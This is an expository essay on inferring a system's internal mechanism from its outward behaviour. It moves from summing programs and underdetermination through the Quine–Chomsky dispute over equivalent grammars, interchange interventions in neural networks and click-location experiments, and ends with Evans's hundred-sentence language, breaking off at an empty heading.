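# Inferring a system's internal mechanism from its behaviour

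## Behaviour, mechanism and the gap between them

Inferring a mechanism from behaviour means using a record of a system's outputs to work out how the system produces them. Linguists do this when they attribute rules of grammar to speakers, psychologists when they time people's answers, and engineers when they test a program whose code they cannot see. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same task, because training produces a network that can do a job without anyone having written down the steps. The inference is difficult in each of these fields because different internal steps can produce the same outputs.

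Two programs can compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways and always return the same answer. One adds the numbers one at a time in a loop, while the other uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 7, the loop performs seven additions and the formula computes 7 × 8 / 2. Both return 28, so someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell which program had produced them.

The two programs do differ in running time. Wermelinger (2024), in *Sum of 1 to n*, timed both on the same inputs. At n = 1, the loop took 152.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and the formula 88.2. At n = 1,024, the loop took about 23,184 and the formula 104. Between n = 512 and n = 1,024, the loop's time roughly doubled, as expected with twice as many additions to do, while the formula's hardly changed. Whether an observer can tell the two programs apart by their behaviour therefore depends on what the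 observer records.

### The terms

Behaviour is what a system outputs for each input, and we always observe it at some level of detail. The final answer gives less detail than probabilities, response times and the pattern of errors, and two systems that match on the final answer can differ on any of these. A mechanism is the set of internal parts, states and causal steps that produce the behaviour. In the loop program, the mechanism is a stored total and a repeated addition.

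Two rule systems or machines are extensionally equivalent if they yield exactly the same outputs over the whole domain in question. (Quine's argument about rival grammars of English relies on this notion.) Whether they are equivalent can therefore depend on the domain. Wermelinger's exercise requires a total of zero whenever n is below 1. He first tested both programs, the loop and the formula, on −1, 1, 4 and 7, and both passed. But the formula was wrong, since it returns 10 at n = −5. It passed at −1 only because −1 × 0 / 2 happens to be zero. The loop and the formula are thus extensionally equivalent over the whole numbers from −1 upwards, but not over all whole numbers. Wermelinger then added a line that returns zero for any n below 1, which made the two programs agree everywhere.

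A mechanism is identifiable when the evidence and some stated assumptions together single it out. The conclusion often depends on the assumptions more than it seems to. Running times that stay flat as n grows rule out a plain loop, but they do not single out the formula, because a program that looked up each answer in a stored table could produce them too. Rising times do not prove a loop either, because a programmer could make the formula idle for n steps before it answers. Inferring a loop from rising times therefore requires assuming that the program contains no such delay.

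Sometimes the evidence identifies a mechanism only up to a harmless relabelling. Swapping two units in a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the computation unchanged, so it does not matter that which unit is number one cannot be determined from the data.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: what it computes, which representation and algorithm it uses, and what it is physically made of. In an example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a supermarket cash register performs addition at the first level. At the second, it may add decimal digits from right to left, with carrying, or it may add binary digits. At the third, it may be built from gears or silicon. The loop and the corrected formula are the same at the first level but differ at the second. Their timings depend on both the second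 and third levels: the 152.7 nanoseconds depend heavily on the computer, whereas the growth with n comes mostly from the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that facts at the lower level can narrow the choice at the one above, so that a brain's need to save energy, for instance, makes some algorithms more plausible than others. They want such constraints because many kinds of network could, in principle, solve a given task by any conceivable algorithm.

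### When more data would help, and when it would not

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Sometimes there is too little data, as when Wermelinger's first four tests left open whether the bare formula was correct for every n, and a fifth test settled it. The loop and the corrected formula, however, give the same answer for every n, so comparing their answers can't distinguish them, but timing them or reading the code can.

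The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They could have bought eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, or two and four. Rereading the total on the receipt would not show which. Learning that the bag held seven pieces of fruit would add a second equation, and only four apples and three oranges satisfy both.

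*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks of four units each, one whose units feed into each other in loops and one whose signals pass down a chain in a single direction. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give each possible output with exactly the same probability, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit as well can. If the looped network is the true one, the odds in its favour reach about 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, or after about four if the experimenter records all the units. The equivalence holds for that delay and that pair of measurements, and any claim that two systems are "behaviourally identical" should state which measurements it covers.

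In practice it can be hard to know which of the two problems one has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warns that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one using robust features of the data and the other brittle shortcuts. But a brittle shortcut fails on some inputs, so such models are identical only on the inputs somebody has tried, and a better choice of test could in principle expose the difference. The survey is right that this is little comfort if the difference first appears as a failure in real use. Algebra proves that the loop and the formula agree for every n from 1 upwards, but nobody has a proof of that kind for two large language models.

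A hypothesis about mechanism rarely predicts anything without other assumptions. If the prediction fails, the failure does not show which assumption to give up, a problem that *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls "holist underdetermination". Suppose someone expects a loop but finds running times that do not grow with the input. There may be no loop, or the programmer may have written one and the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, may have replaced it with the formula, as some compilers do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy (2025)* reasonably points out that a network's success at a task does not show how it succeeds. Its behaviour still limits which hypotheses about the mechanism are worth holding.

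### Quine's stronger claim about translation

In both kinds of underdetermination, there is a fact to get right or wrong. The computer, for example, either keeps a running total or does not. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) held a more radical view of translation. He argued that a language could be translated in several equally correct ways that differ in more than style, with no fact about which gives the true meaning.

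Quine's best-known example is a sentence that could be translated as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* gives the general method behind it. The method pairs every physical object with its complement, meaning all of space and time outside that object. Each name is then taken to refer to the complement of what it seemed to refer to, and each predicate to be true of a complement exactly when the old predicate was true of the original object. The two changes cancel, so each sentence as a whole keeps its import. Asking the speaker whether she means a dog or its complement doesn't settle the question, because her reply can be read in the same two ways.

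Quine thought this was a "trivial proof" about the reference of single words. He also claimed that two correct translations could differ in what whole sentences convey, but he had no proof of this, and late in life he called it a "conjecture". The claim is open to doubt because a translation must preserve not only the link between sentences and the circumstances in which people assent to them, but also the links among sentences, such as how accepting one makes a speaker more likely to accept another. It is unclear whether two truly different translations could each do both.

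The thesis is stronger than underdetermination because of Quine's standard for a fact. He held that any real difference must rest on a physical difference somewhere, and he thought that nothing in a speaker's nerves or dispositions to speak would favour one rival translation over another. The loop and the formula clearly differ by that standard, since they put the same processor through different states. One can therefore accept Quine's argument about rabbits and still think there is a fact about which algorithm a machine runs. His behaviourism also left room for studying internal mechanisms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes him as saying that it "disciplines data, not explanation", and he expressly welcomed neurology.

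### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple non-linear step to the sum (such as replacing negative values with zero), and passes the outcome on. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

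Training starts from random weights. A program then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, typically determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data and training procedure but different seeds end with different weights, even if the finished networks perform equally well.

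Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintain a list of numbers for each token's position. Every layer adds to these lists. Part of the addition comes from attention heads, which carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the others and adds a mix of information from them, weighted accordingly. The rest comes from a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. As Barez and colleagues explain, the list at any layer is the starting list plus everything the heads and blocks have added (leaving aside a rescaling step). This makes experiments easier because a researcher can replace one head's contribution with a different one.

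The model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A token's probability is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values for all the tokens. If there are two candidates with logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88. With logits of 1 and 0 it gets 0.73. A model that always outputs its most likely token would give the same answer in both cases, so only the probabilities would show the difference. Logits of 5 and 3 also give 0.88, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Even exact probabilities therefore determine only the differences between logits.

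### The interchange intervention

Recording activations shows what goes on inside a network, but not whether a given activation affects the output. To find that out, researchers change the activation. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a "base" input but set some activations to the values they would take on a different, "source" input, then observe the output. Taking the substitute values from a source input keeps them realistic. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction (2026)* notes that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to allow only values that arise from the model.

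He, Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks with six hidden units (units between input and output). Each network processes a string of six binary digits and must output 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A natural hypothesis is that, after three digits, some of the hidden units carry the parity so far (odd or even), which the network then updates. Suppose the base string is 110010, which contains three ones, so the right output is 1, and the source string starts with 100. The experimenter lets the network process 110, replaces the activations of the chosen units with those that 100 produces, and lets the network continue with 010. If these units carry the parity, the network should now behave as if it had processed 100010, which has two ones, and output 0.

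The prediction comes from making the same swap in the hypothetical algorithm, where anyone can work out the result beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations (2023)* points out that for the network, one has to run the experiment. A single success proves little, because in half of all cases the base and source digits have the same parity, and the predicted output is then the one the network would have given anyway. *PLOT (2026)* cautions that even a high success rate over many pairs supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not establish that the match is exact.

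The six-unit networks have only 512 combinations of base, source and remaining digits, so He, Wu and colleagues could compute the interventions' success rate over all of them. They trained thirty such networks, and all reached 100% accuracy on the task. In ten, swapping two hidden units was enough to make more than 90% of the interventions succeed. Nineteen needed three units, and one needed four.

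## Two grammars for one language: Quine against Chomsky

Linguists can't swap the activations of a person who is speaking English, so they have had to infer a speaker's rules mostly from the sentences the speaker utters and accepts. Quine and the American linguist Noam Chomsky disagreed about how much can be inferred from such evidence. Chomsky had founded generative grammar, the project of writing explicit rules that produce every sentence of a language along with its structure. He thought the right grammar described something in the speaker's mind. In a 1970 paper, *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine asked what this claim could mean if two different grammars produced exactly the same sentences.

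### The Danish schoolboys

Quine imagines two systems of English grammar, one in the old style of the Latin grammarians and the other a more streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He stipulates that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning they determine the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, though he admits that the real systems differ at some points. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the old system, boys at another learn it by Jespersen's, and in the end they all sound alike.

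In Quine's terms, a rule fits behaviour when it describes it accurately. A rule guides behaviour when the rule helps to cause the behaviour, and he requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Both systems therefore fit the English of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the English of native speakers but don't guide it, except for the occasional rule that someone remembers from school.

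Quine says that Chomsky and his followers place native speakers between fitting rules and being guided by them. On their view, speakers heed definite rules that they cannot state, so one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Gareth Evans later proposed a test for it. Quine accepts that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, because nobody could have learned infinitely many sentences one at a time. He also accepts talk of unconscious conformity to a rule, since even a falling stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. But he objects to the idea that a speaker unconsciously prefers one set of rules to another set with the same results.

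One might object that there is no real problem, because any rival to a good grammar would be hopelessly complicated. Quine answers that linguists could then choose the simplest grammar that gives the right sentences, as they always had. In his view, claims about the speaker's mind would add something only if there were quite different grammars of comparable simplicity. He expects that there are, because mathematicians often find different sets of axioms for the same theorems. But claims about the mind could add something even if there were no such grammars. Suppose n(n+1)/2 were the only short program for summing the whole numbers from 1 to n. A computer could still be running a longer one, so the claim that it runs the short one would add something, and it might be false.

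### What a preference would have to change

Quine argues that following one grammar rather than an equivalent one must make a difference to a speaker's dispositions, meaning what she would do in observable circumstances. Her judgements about which strings of words are well-formed cannot reveal which grammar she follows, because the two grammars agree on all of them. He suggests that the difference might show in the transformations she would make or accept, such as turning a statement into a question, or in the inferences she would draw.

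A person's inferences can reveal how they group the parts of an expression when the grouping changes the result. In 8 − 3 − 2, someone who groups the first two numbers gets 3, while someone who groups the last two gets 7. In 8 + 3 + 2, both get 13. Some English phrases are like the subtraction. A listener who groups "old men and women" as "old men" plus "women" will not conclude that the women are old, but a listener who groups "men and women" first will. Quine's hard cases are like the addition, because the two grammars divide the sentence differently without changing its meaning.

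Chomsky had already expressed doubts about verbal dispositions in a 1968 reply to Quine. He dismissed the probability of a sentence as a useless notion, because his chance of uttering a given English sentence was indistinguishable from his chance of uttering a given Japanese one. Quine objected that this left out the circumstances, like measuring the solubility of sugar by how often it dissolves, whether or not it is in water. The circumstance he had in mind was a questionnaire, in which the linguist offers a sentence and the speaker assents, dissents, hesitates or finds it bizarre. Quine's argument is stronger here, because generative linguists rely on these dispositions whenever they ask a speaker whether a sentence sounds right.

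He also points out that well-formedness is not simply a matter of what speakers accept. Most people would find the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example "This stone is thinking about Vienna" bizarre, yet grammarians count it as grammatical. In Quine's account, a grammarian starts from sentences that people utter or accept without surprise, then devises the simplest rules that cover them and exclude really bizarre strings of words. Occasionally the grammarian even rejects something a native speaker has said, if this makes the rules much simpler. The infinite set of sentences on which the two grammars agree therefore depends partly on the grammarian's simplifications.

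### Asking the speakers

Quine next considers a sentence made up of three parts, A, B and C. Its immediate constituents (the largest parts into which it divides) are AB and C in one grammar, and A and BC in the other. In "The dog chased the cat", for instance, one grammar might join "chased" to "the dog" and the other to "the cat". Both grammars allow the sentence, and the question is which division speakers tacitly make.

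Asking speakers which division is the real one puts to them the question we are trying to answer, and they have no clearer idea than we do of what it means. Quine calls this an "oddly warped circle". Agreement among the speakers wouldn't be enough to break it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people when one sound was twice as loud as another, and their answers varied in a regular way with physical volume. Quine could think of several explanations. The listeners could all have misjudged the physical volume in the same way, or they could have had the same experience and meant the same by "twice as loud", or their experiences and their use of the phrase could both have differed in ways that cancelled out. The same caution applies to a language model's description of how it adds two numbers, which may not match its computation.

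An experiment in Geneva avoided the circle. Léo Apostel and his colleagues wanted to know whether people recognise analytic sentences, which are true by meaning alone, such as "Bachelors are unmarried". They drew up several untitled lists of sentences, one containing only sentences they regarded as analytic, and asked people to sort further sentences into the right lists. People could do this without knowing the word "analytic". Quine reports that the outcome was at best indecisive, but the design is good, and one could look for a similar task that depends on the constituents of a sentence without mentioning them.

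Quine grants that such an inquiry could convince him that one system of rules is in the speaker's mind in a way that an equivalent system is not, but he would first want clearer criteria for deciding this. He took a stronger position on translation, where he held that there was no fact to discover.

### Deep structure as paraphrase

Quine thought that linguists could keep most of their theory without making claims about minds. Generative grammars assign each sentence a tree that shows how it divides into parts. The philosopher Peter Geach had argued that a grammar must distinguish real parts from spurious ones, so that it does not treat "Plato was bald" as a part of "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald". Quine agreed that trees are useful for this, because rules for building further sentences are easier to state if they can refer to the trees of earlier ones. That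 is a good reason to use trees even if speakers have no preference between equivalent grammars.

Quine says the same of deep structure. In Chomsky's theory at the time, this was an underlying form of the sentence, which transformations (rules that move, add or delete parts) turned into the form people speak. Quine compares it to the logical form that philosophers assign to sentences. A pupil who turns a problem about rowing up and down a river into equations is rewriting the problem so that she can solve it, not uncovering equations hidden in the words. Logicians rewrite sentences for similar reasons.

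People may also rewrite a sentence differently for different purposes. A logician can turn "Plato is bald" into "There is something that is bald and is identical with Plato", or in symbols, replace Fa with ∃x(Fx ∧ a = x). Names then occur only beside the identity sign, which simplifies the laws of logic and removes puzzles about names that refer to nothing. But an algebraist would soon give up if she had to paraphrase every complex expression this way instead of substituting it directly. Logicians also drop tense and treat times like places, which avoids the mistake of inferring from "George V married Queen Mary" and "Queen Mary is a widow" that George V married a widow. A grammar of English, however, can hardly do without tense. Quine therefore sees no reason to think that any of these paraphrases was already in the original sentence.

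His examples show that a paraphrase can be useful without describing anything in the speaker, but not that the speaker has no such structure. A programmer may draw the expression 8 − 3 − 2 as a tree for convenience, but many compilers build that tree in memory before they produce machine code.

### Chomsky and the interior of the sun

Chomsky's fullest comparison with another science is in a 1976 article, "On the biological basis of language capacities", later a chapter of his book *Rules and Representations* (1980). The linguist Rudolf Botha quotes and criticises it at length in *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (1979). Chomsky begins with the sentence "Violins are easy to play sonatas on". English speakers can ask "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" but not "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?" He explains this by assuming that the underlying structure contains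 an unspoken relative clause, and that the rule that moves question phrases to the front generally cannot move them out of such a clause. He then attributes "psychological reality" to that structure and to the computation applied to it. By this he means only that he tentatively proposes that his theory is true.

Chomsky compares linguists, who infer a hidden mechanism from linguistic behaviour, to astronomers, who infer the thermonuclear reactions inside the sun from the light that its outermost layers emit. If asked how they know that these reactions are real, astronomers can repeat the evidence and show how the theory explains it, or they can look for more direct evidence, such as neutrinos, particles that escape from the sun's interior into space. Even neutrinos cannot settle the matter conclusively. On this view, the choice between rival grammars is a case of the ordinary underdetermination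 found in every science. According to the philosopher Michael Devitt, Chomsky shows the same attitude in *Rules and Representations*, where he is impatient with the question of whether grammatical rules are psychologically real because he sees a grammar as a scientific theory like any other.

Botha checked the astrophysical article that Chomsky had used, by John Bahcall and Raymond Davis, and found that it differed rather a lot from Chomsky's account. Bahcall and Davis had measured the sun's neutrinos and found a large disagreement with the theory. They regarded the experiment as crucial and wanted another one to establish whether the astronomy or the physics was at fault. They did not think to repeat the evidence from sunlight. Botha concludes that the comparison obscures fundamental differences in method. Bahcall and Davis were testing their theory to find its faults, whereas Chomsky described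 them as trying to show that it was true.

Around 2001, experiments showed that neutrinos change type on their way to Earth, and Davis's detector could register only one type. The theory of the sun had been right, and the mistake was in the physics of neutrinos. So Chomsky was justified in saying that more direct evidence need not be conclusive, though Botha was also justified in valuing it, because observing sunlight could never have exposed the mistake about neutrinos.

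Two theories of the sun that agree about its light may disagree about its neutrinos, so an astronomer knows where to look next. Quine's case is harder because equivalent grammars agree about every sentence, so a linguist needs some other kind of evidence to choose between them. Chomsky thought there was plenty of it, and in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* (2007) he says that speakers' judgements are far from the only relevant evidence, which might also come from language acquisition, aphasia (the loss of language through brain damage), neuroscience, biochemistry or "in fact any source".

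### Strings and structures

Chomsky also rejects the idea that two grammars are equivalent whenever they yield the same strings of words. In his terms, a grammar strongly generates expressions with a hierarchical structure and weakly generates the strings that correspond to them. He holds that only the structured expressions matter in the study of human language, because they connect with both thought and speech. He even finds it unclear what the set of well-formed strings would be for a human language, since people often use and perfectly understand sentences that are deviant in some way. Quine starts from nearly the same observation but infers that the grammarian rounds off the data, whereas Chomsky infers that strings were the wrong thing to study.

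This helps where structure affects meaning. "John rudely departed" can mean that John left in a rude manner or that it was rude of him to leave, and a grammar that gave the string only one structure would have trouble explaining the ambiguity. Speakers' understanding of a sentence is also a disposition of the kind Quine asked for. But this doesn't help with the cases that resemble addition, where both ways of dividing the string give the same meaning.

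Pronunciation can provide evidence too. A review of Chomsky's work in The New York Review of Books gives the example of "want to", which English speakers often contract to "wanna". They can contract it in "Who do you want to meet?" but not in "Who do you want to meet Bill?" In Chomsky's theory, "who" has moved to the front and left behind an unspoken trace. In the second question, the trace sits between "want" and "to" and blocks the contraction. This elegantly explains a pattern that speakers follow without thinking, but a rival grammar could exclude the bad contraction by a separate rule, and the two grammars would again agree on every string. The evidence favours the trace only if the grammar that includes it also explains other things.

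Evidence from other languages might help us choose between grammars that fit English equally well. Chomsky believes that all humans start with essentially the same language faculty, which permits only some grammars. If so, studies of Japanese or Navajo could count against a grammar of English that gets every English sentence right. Quine was suspicious of such universals. A linguist who finds subjects and predicates in every language may have put them there by translating each language into English, and the grammars of those languages may also have equivalent rivals. His warning is fair, but a restriction that has to work for many languages leaves room for fewer rival grammars than English alone does.

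*Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, a commentary hosted by Leipzig University, quotes at length from an essay in which Chomsky calls the procedure in a speaker's head an "I-language". He concedes there that two distinct I-languages might in principle generate the same set of structures, but adds that the innate restrictions on language may be so tight that this never happens. Quine's problem can therefore arise again for grammars that agree on structures as well as strings, and Chomsky's answer is an empirical conjecture about the human brain.

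### Where listeners hear clicks

The best-known attempt to find grammatical structure in something other than speakers' judgements began with Fodor and Bever's *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (1965). They played people recorded sentences that each contained a click, and asked where the click had occurred. intro2psycholing's *click location* illustrates the task with "The teacher who taught the biggest class was given extra pay by his principal". If the click comes in the middle of "class", listeners are likely to report it at the end of the word, where the clause "who taught the biggest class" ends.

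Fodor and Bever found that listeners tended to hear clicks as closer to the nearest major syntactic boundary than they were, and located a click correctly more often when it was at such a boundary. They took this to mean that listeners perceive the constituents of a sentence as units, which resist interruption. But the listeners might have been following the speaker's intonation instead. In 1966 Merrill Garrett, Bever and Fodor ran another experiment to rule this out, and their results again favoured syntactic structure.

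Like the Geneva lists, the task reveals something about constituents without asking about them. In principle, it could also decide between the two grammars in Quine's example, which allow exactly the same sentences but predict different errors in locating the click. An experimenter could play the click in the middle of "chased" in "The dog chased the cat". If speakers join the verb to "the dog", the main boundary comes after "chased", and they should report the click later than it occurred. If they join it to "the cat", the boundary comes before "chased", and they should report the click earlier.

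In practice the results show less than this, because they concern major boundaries, such as the end of a clause, and rival grammars would usually agree about those. A listener who has lost track of the click may also guess that it came at a natural break, in which case the error arises when she answers and not when she listens. The psychologist Arthur Reber found that people placed clicks too late at the start of an experiment and too early after some practice, and that the size of the displacement depended on how much information the sentence carried. Attention and habits of response therefore affect where people report a click, and an experimenter has to separate these effects from those of syntax. Even then, the result would show where listeners divide a sentence but not which rules they use, because two grammars that draw the same boundaries would predict the same reported click positions.

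In the essay reproduced in *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, Chomsky says that the click experiments had so far revealed more about the validity of the method than about phrase boundaries, for which linguists had much stronger evidence of other kinds. He adds that if the method proved reliable, linguists might use it where that evidence was indecisive. This is sensible, because psychologists could test the method on undisputed boundaries before applying it to disputed ones, just as people check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water before trusting it in between. Quine could still ask what makes the undisputed boundaries real. But if speakers' judgements, inferences and errors in locating clicks all pointed to the same divisions, it would be hard to maintain that they were merely a convenience for grammarians.

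Botha made a more damaging objection in another study, *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories* (1979). Chomsky had written that evidence might come from "many and varied sources", but he also described linguistic competence in abstraction from the other mental systems that affect actual speech. Botha argues that this abstraction makes data about those systems irrelevant by stipulation. In the click experiments, for example, a linguist could attribute the results to grammar when listeners report a click where the grammar predicts, and otherwise to memory. Linguists can avoid this by stating beforehand which results would count against which grammar, and by measuring the effects of memory and guessing separately.

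### A grammar of sentences or of minds

The philosopher Stephen Stich also objected, in 1972, to treating one of several possible grammars as the one that speakers have internalised. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, says that Stich's objection was identical to Quine's and that philosophers have repeated it ever since. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky had answered Quine, but he disagrees and recommends a third position, which he finds in Devitt.

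Devitt's *Linguistics Is Not Psychology* (2003) starts by distinguishing an ability from its products. A theory of horseshoes would describe their iron, shape and nail holes, while a theory of the blacksmith's skill would describe something in his mind or body. Nobody would confuse these two theories, but Devitt thinks linguists make that mistake about language. A grammar describes the sentences that competent speakers produce, and it can be true of those sentences whatever goes on in the speakers' heads.

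Some products, unlike horseshoes, are what they are because of rules. Devitt calls these structure rules and distinguishes them from processing rules, which govern how something makes the products. A bishop in chess moves only diagonally, but a player can move it without first thinking "this is a bishop, so it moves diagonally". The honeybee's dance is another good example. A returning bee runs along the vertical honeycomb at an angle to the vertical equal to the angle between the direction of the food and that of the sun. Scientists knew this structure rule for some time without knowing how the bee follows it, and suggestions included sensitivity to the earth's magnetic field and to polarised light.

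For the Danish schoolboys, this means both grammars can be true of English, while which rules are at work in each boy remains a separate question. Devitt doesn't deny that a grammar might also describe the speaker's mind, but he thinks this needs an additional psychological assumption. He attributes one to Chomsky, that speakers unconsciously represent the rules and know them as one knows a fact, and sees no evidence for it. He therefore rejects the inference from a well-supported grammar to rules in the mind, which he calls the "very fast argument".

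The distinction between structure rules and processing rules is sound, and it applies to the programs that add the numbers from 1 to n, since a formula can give all the right answers without being the method the computer uses. But it doesn't resolve Quine's example, because the grammars that divide ABC differently disagree about the structure of the sentence itself. Devitt needs some fact about the sentence that makes one division right. Where both divisions give the same meaning, it is hard to see what that fact could be, unless it is a fact about speakers. He could accept both divisions as correct in such cases, which would bring him close to Quine.

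Slezak defends Chomsky by arguing that Devitt, who takes "linguistic reality" to be the physical sounds and marks people produce, neglects the difference between a particular utterance and its type. This is a serious difficulty, because the sound of "dog" and the ink marks that spell it have little in common physically, and it is not obvious how to explain why they count as the same word without mentioning speakers. Slezak also maintains that Chomsky has explicitly rejected the view of unconscious knowledge that Devitt attributes to him, and that Chomsky's grammars are computational models of the kind found throughout cognitive science.

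His model for this is Descartes, who suggested that the mind works out how far away an object is from the separation and direction of the two eyes, much as a surveyor finds the distance to a place he can't reach by sighting it from two points. A person who sees how far away a tree is isn't aware of doing geometry, but a geometrical computation may still correctly explain what she sees. Slezak is right that such a theory needn't credit her with knowing any theorems.

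But this reply works better against Devitt than against Quine. Suppose the eyes are a distance b apart and their lines of sight make angles α and β with the line between them. The object's distance from that line is b/(cot α + cot β), or equivalently b sin α sin β/sin(α + β). The theory that the visual system triangulates doesn't settle which of these formulas it computes. To find out, one would need evidence about errors, timing or the brain itself.

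### Language models as theories of human language

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi revived the dispute in "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He argued that these models are themselves theories of language, and that they learn it with a relatively unconstrained architecture, which would show that a learner needs no innate grammar. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that two systems can behave the same way without sharing a mechanism. They borrow an example of two clocks that look identical from the outside, although one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who had opened only the digital clock would be wrong to conclude that the other worked the same way.

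Their objection is stronger against the claim that language models are theories of human language than against the claim about innate grammar. If Piantadosi only wants to prove that language can be learned without a built-in grammar, it doesn't matter how the learner works, and the important reply is about the amount of data. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears no more than about ten million words a year, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on 300 billion tokens. A child would need some 30,000 years to hear as much. Kodner and colleagues also doubt that the architecture is unconstrained. In one study they cite, researchers trained different kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a rule about hierarchical structure and a rule about linear order. Transformers apparently inferred the hierarchical rule, while some other architectures inferred the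 linear one, so each kind of network had its own bias.

Piantadosi had also cited tests on which models appear to know English grammar. A widely used one, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences and checks whether the model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. Some pairs test whether a verb agrees with its subject, even when another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes". Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of these pairs the subject was right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun came between them, but the verb always agreed with the first noun in the sentence. A model could therefore get every pair right by following the rule "agree with the leftmost noun", without identifying the subject.

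This resembles the formula that passed its first four tests and failed on −5. The leftmost-noun rule and the real rule of English are not extensionally equivalent, because the leftmost-noun rule would require "are" in a sentence such as "Behind the trees the dog is barking". Kodner and colleagues acknowledge that a shortcut can exist without any model using it. They recommend better-controlled tests and examining the model's internal states, though they regard neither as a complete solution.

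Researchers also compare the mistakes that children and neural networks make. Children learning English, German or Spanish apply regular patterns to irregular verbs, saying "feeled" for "felt", and such forms make up 5% to 10% of what they produce in the relevant studies. The opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", is far rarer, at about 0.2% in English. According to Kodner and colleagues, neural networks that learn past tenses are far more accurate than they were in the 1980s but still fail to reproduce this asymmetry. For the networks tested, this failure is stronger evidence of a mechanism different from children's than any list of correct answers could be of a shared one. The comparison covers only learners of verb forms, so it cannot settle how a large language model handles a whole language.

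The argument about clocks applies to generative grammar too. A grammar that matched every judgement of every English speaker would fit them whether or not they used its rules, just as Jespersen's fits both the boys who learned it and those who did not. Kodner and colleagues hold that matching behaviour supports a model only if there are independent reasons to think it is a plausible account of human cognition. For generative grammar, their main reason is that children learn from so little data that they must be choosing from a restricted range of grammars. They note that this argument is not tied to any specific theory of language. It may show that speakers start with some restriction on the grammars they can learn, but it does not identify the rules that any of them ends up using.

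## A language of one hundred sentences: Evans and Davies on tacit knowledge

Quine asked what could count as evidence that a speaker follows one set of rules rather than another that gives the same results. In *Reply: Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, Evans (1981) proposed an answer and illustrated it with a language small enough for anyone to write out the rival theories. These theories state what sentences mean, whereas Quine's grammars only determined which sentences are well-formed.

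### Three theories with the same results

The language has ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so Fa means that John is bald and Gb means that Harry is happy.

Many philosophers follow Donald Davidson in stating the meaning of a sentence by giving the condition under which it is true. Such a theory of meaning starts from axioms and derives a theorem for each sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald". At least three such theories yield the same hundred theorems.

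| Theory | Sample axioms | Number of axioms |
|---|---|---|
| The list | Fa is true if and only if John is bald. Fb is true if and only if Harry is bald. Ga is true if and only if John is happy. | 100 |
| Words and a separate rule | a denotes John. An object satisfies F if and only if it is bald. A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate. | 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 |
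| Words only | a denotes John. F followed by a name is true if and only if the object that the name denotes is bald. | 10 + 10 = 20 |

In the theory with 21 axioms, the rule for combining words implies that Fa is true if and only if the object a denotes satisfies F. That object is John, and he satisfies F if and only if he is bald, so Fa is true if and only if John is bald. The theory with 20 axioms reaches the same theorem in fewer steps because each predicate's axiom already includes the rule for combining it with a name. In the list of one hundred axioms, the theorem is itself an axiom.

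Unlike English, Evans's language is small enough for a speaker to learn one sentence at a time, so we can't dismiss the theory that lists each sentence's meaning separately as unlearnable. Asking her what the sentences mean won't show which theory she tacitly knows, because the theories agree on what every sentence means.

### Twenty states or a hundred

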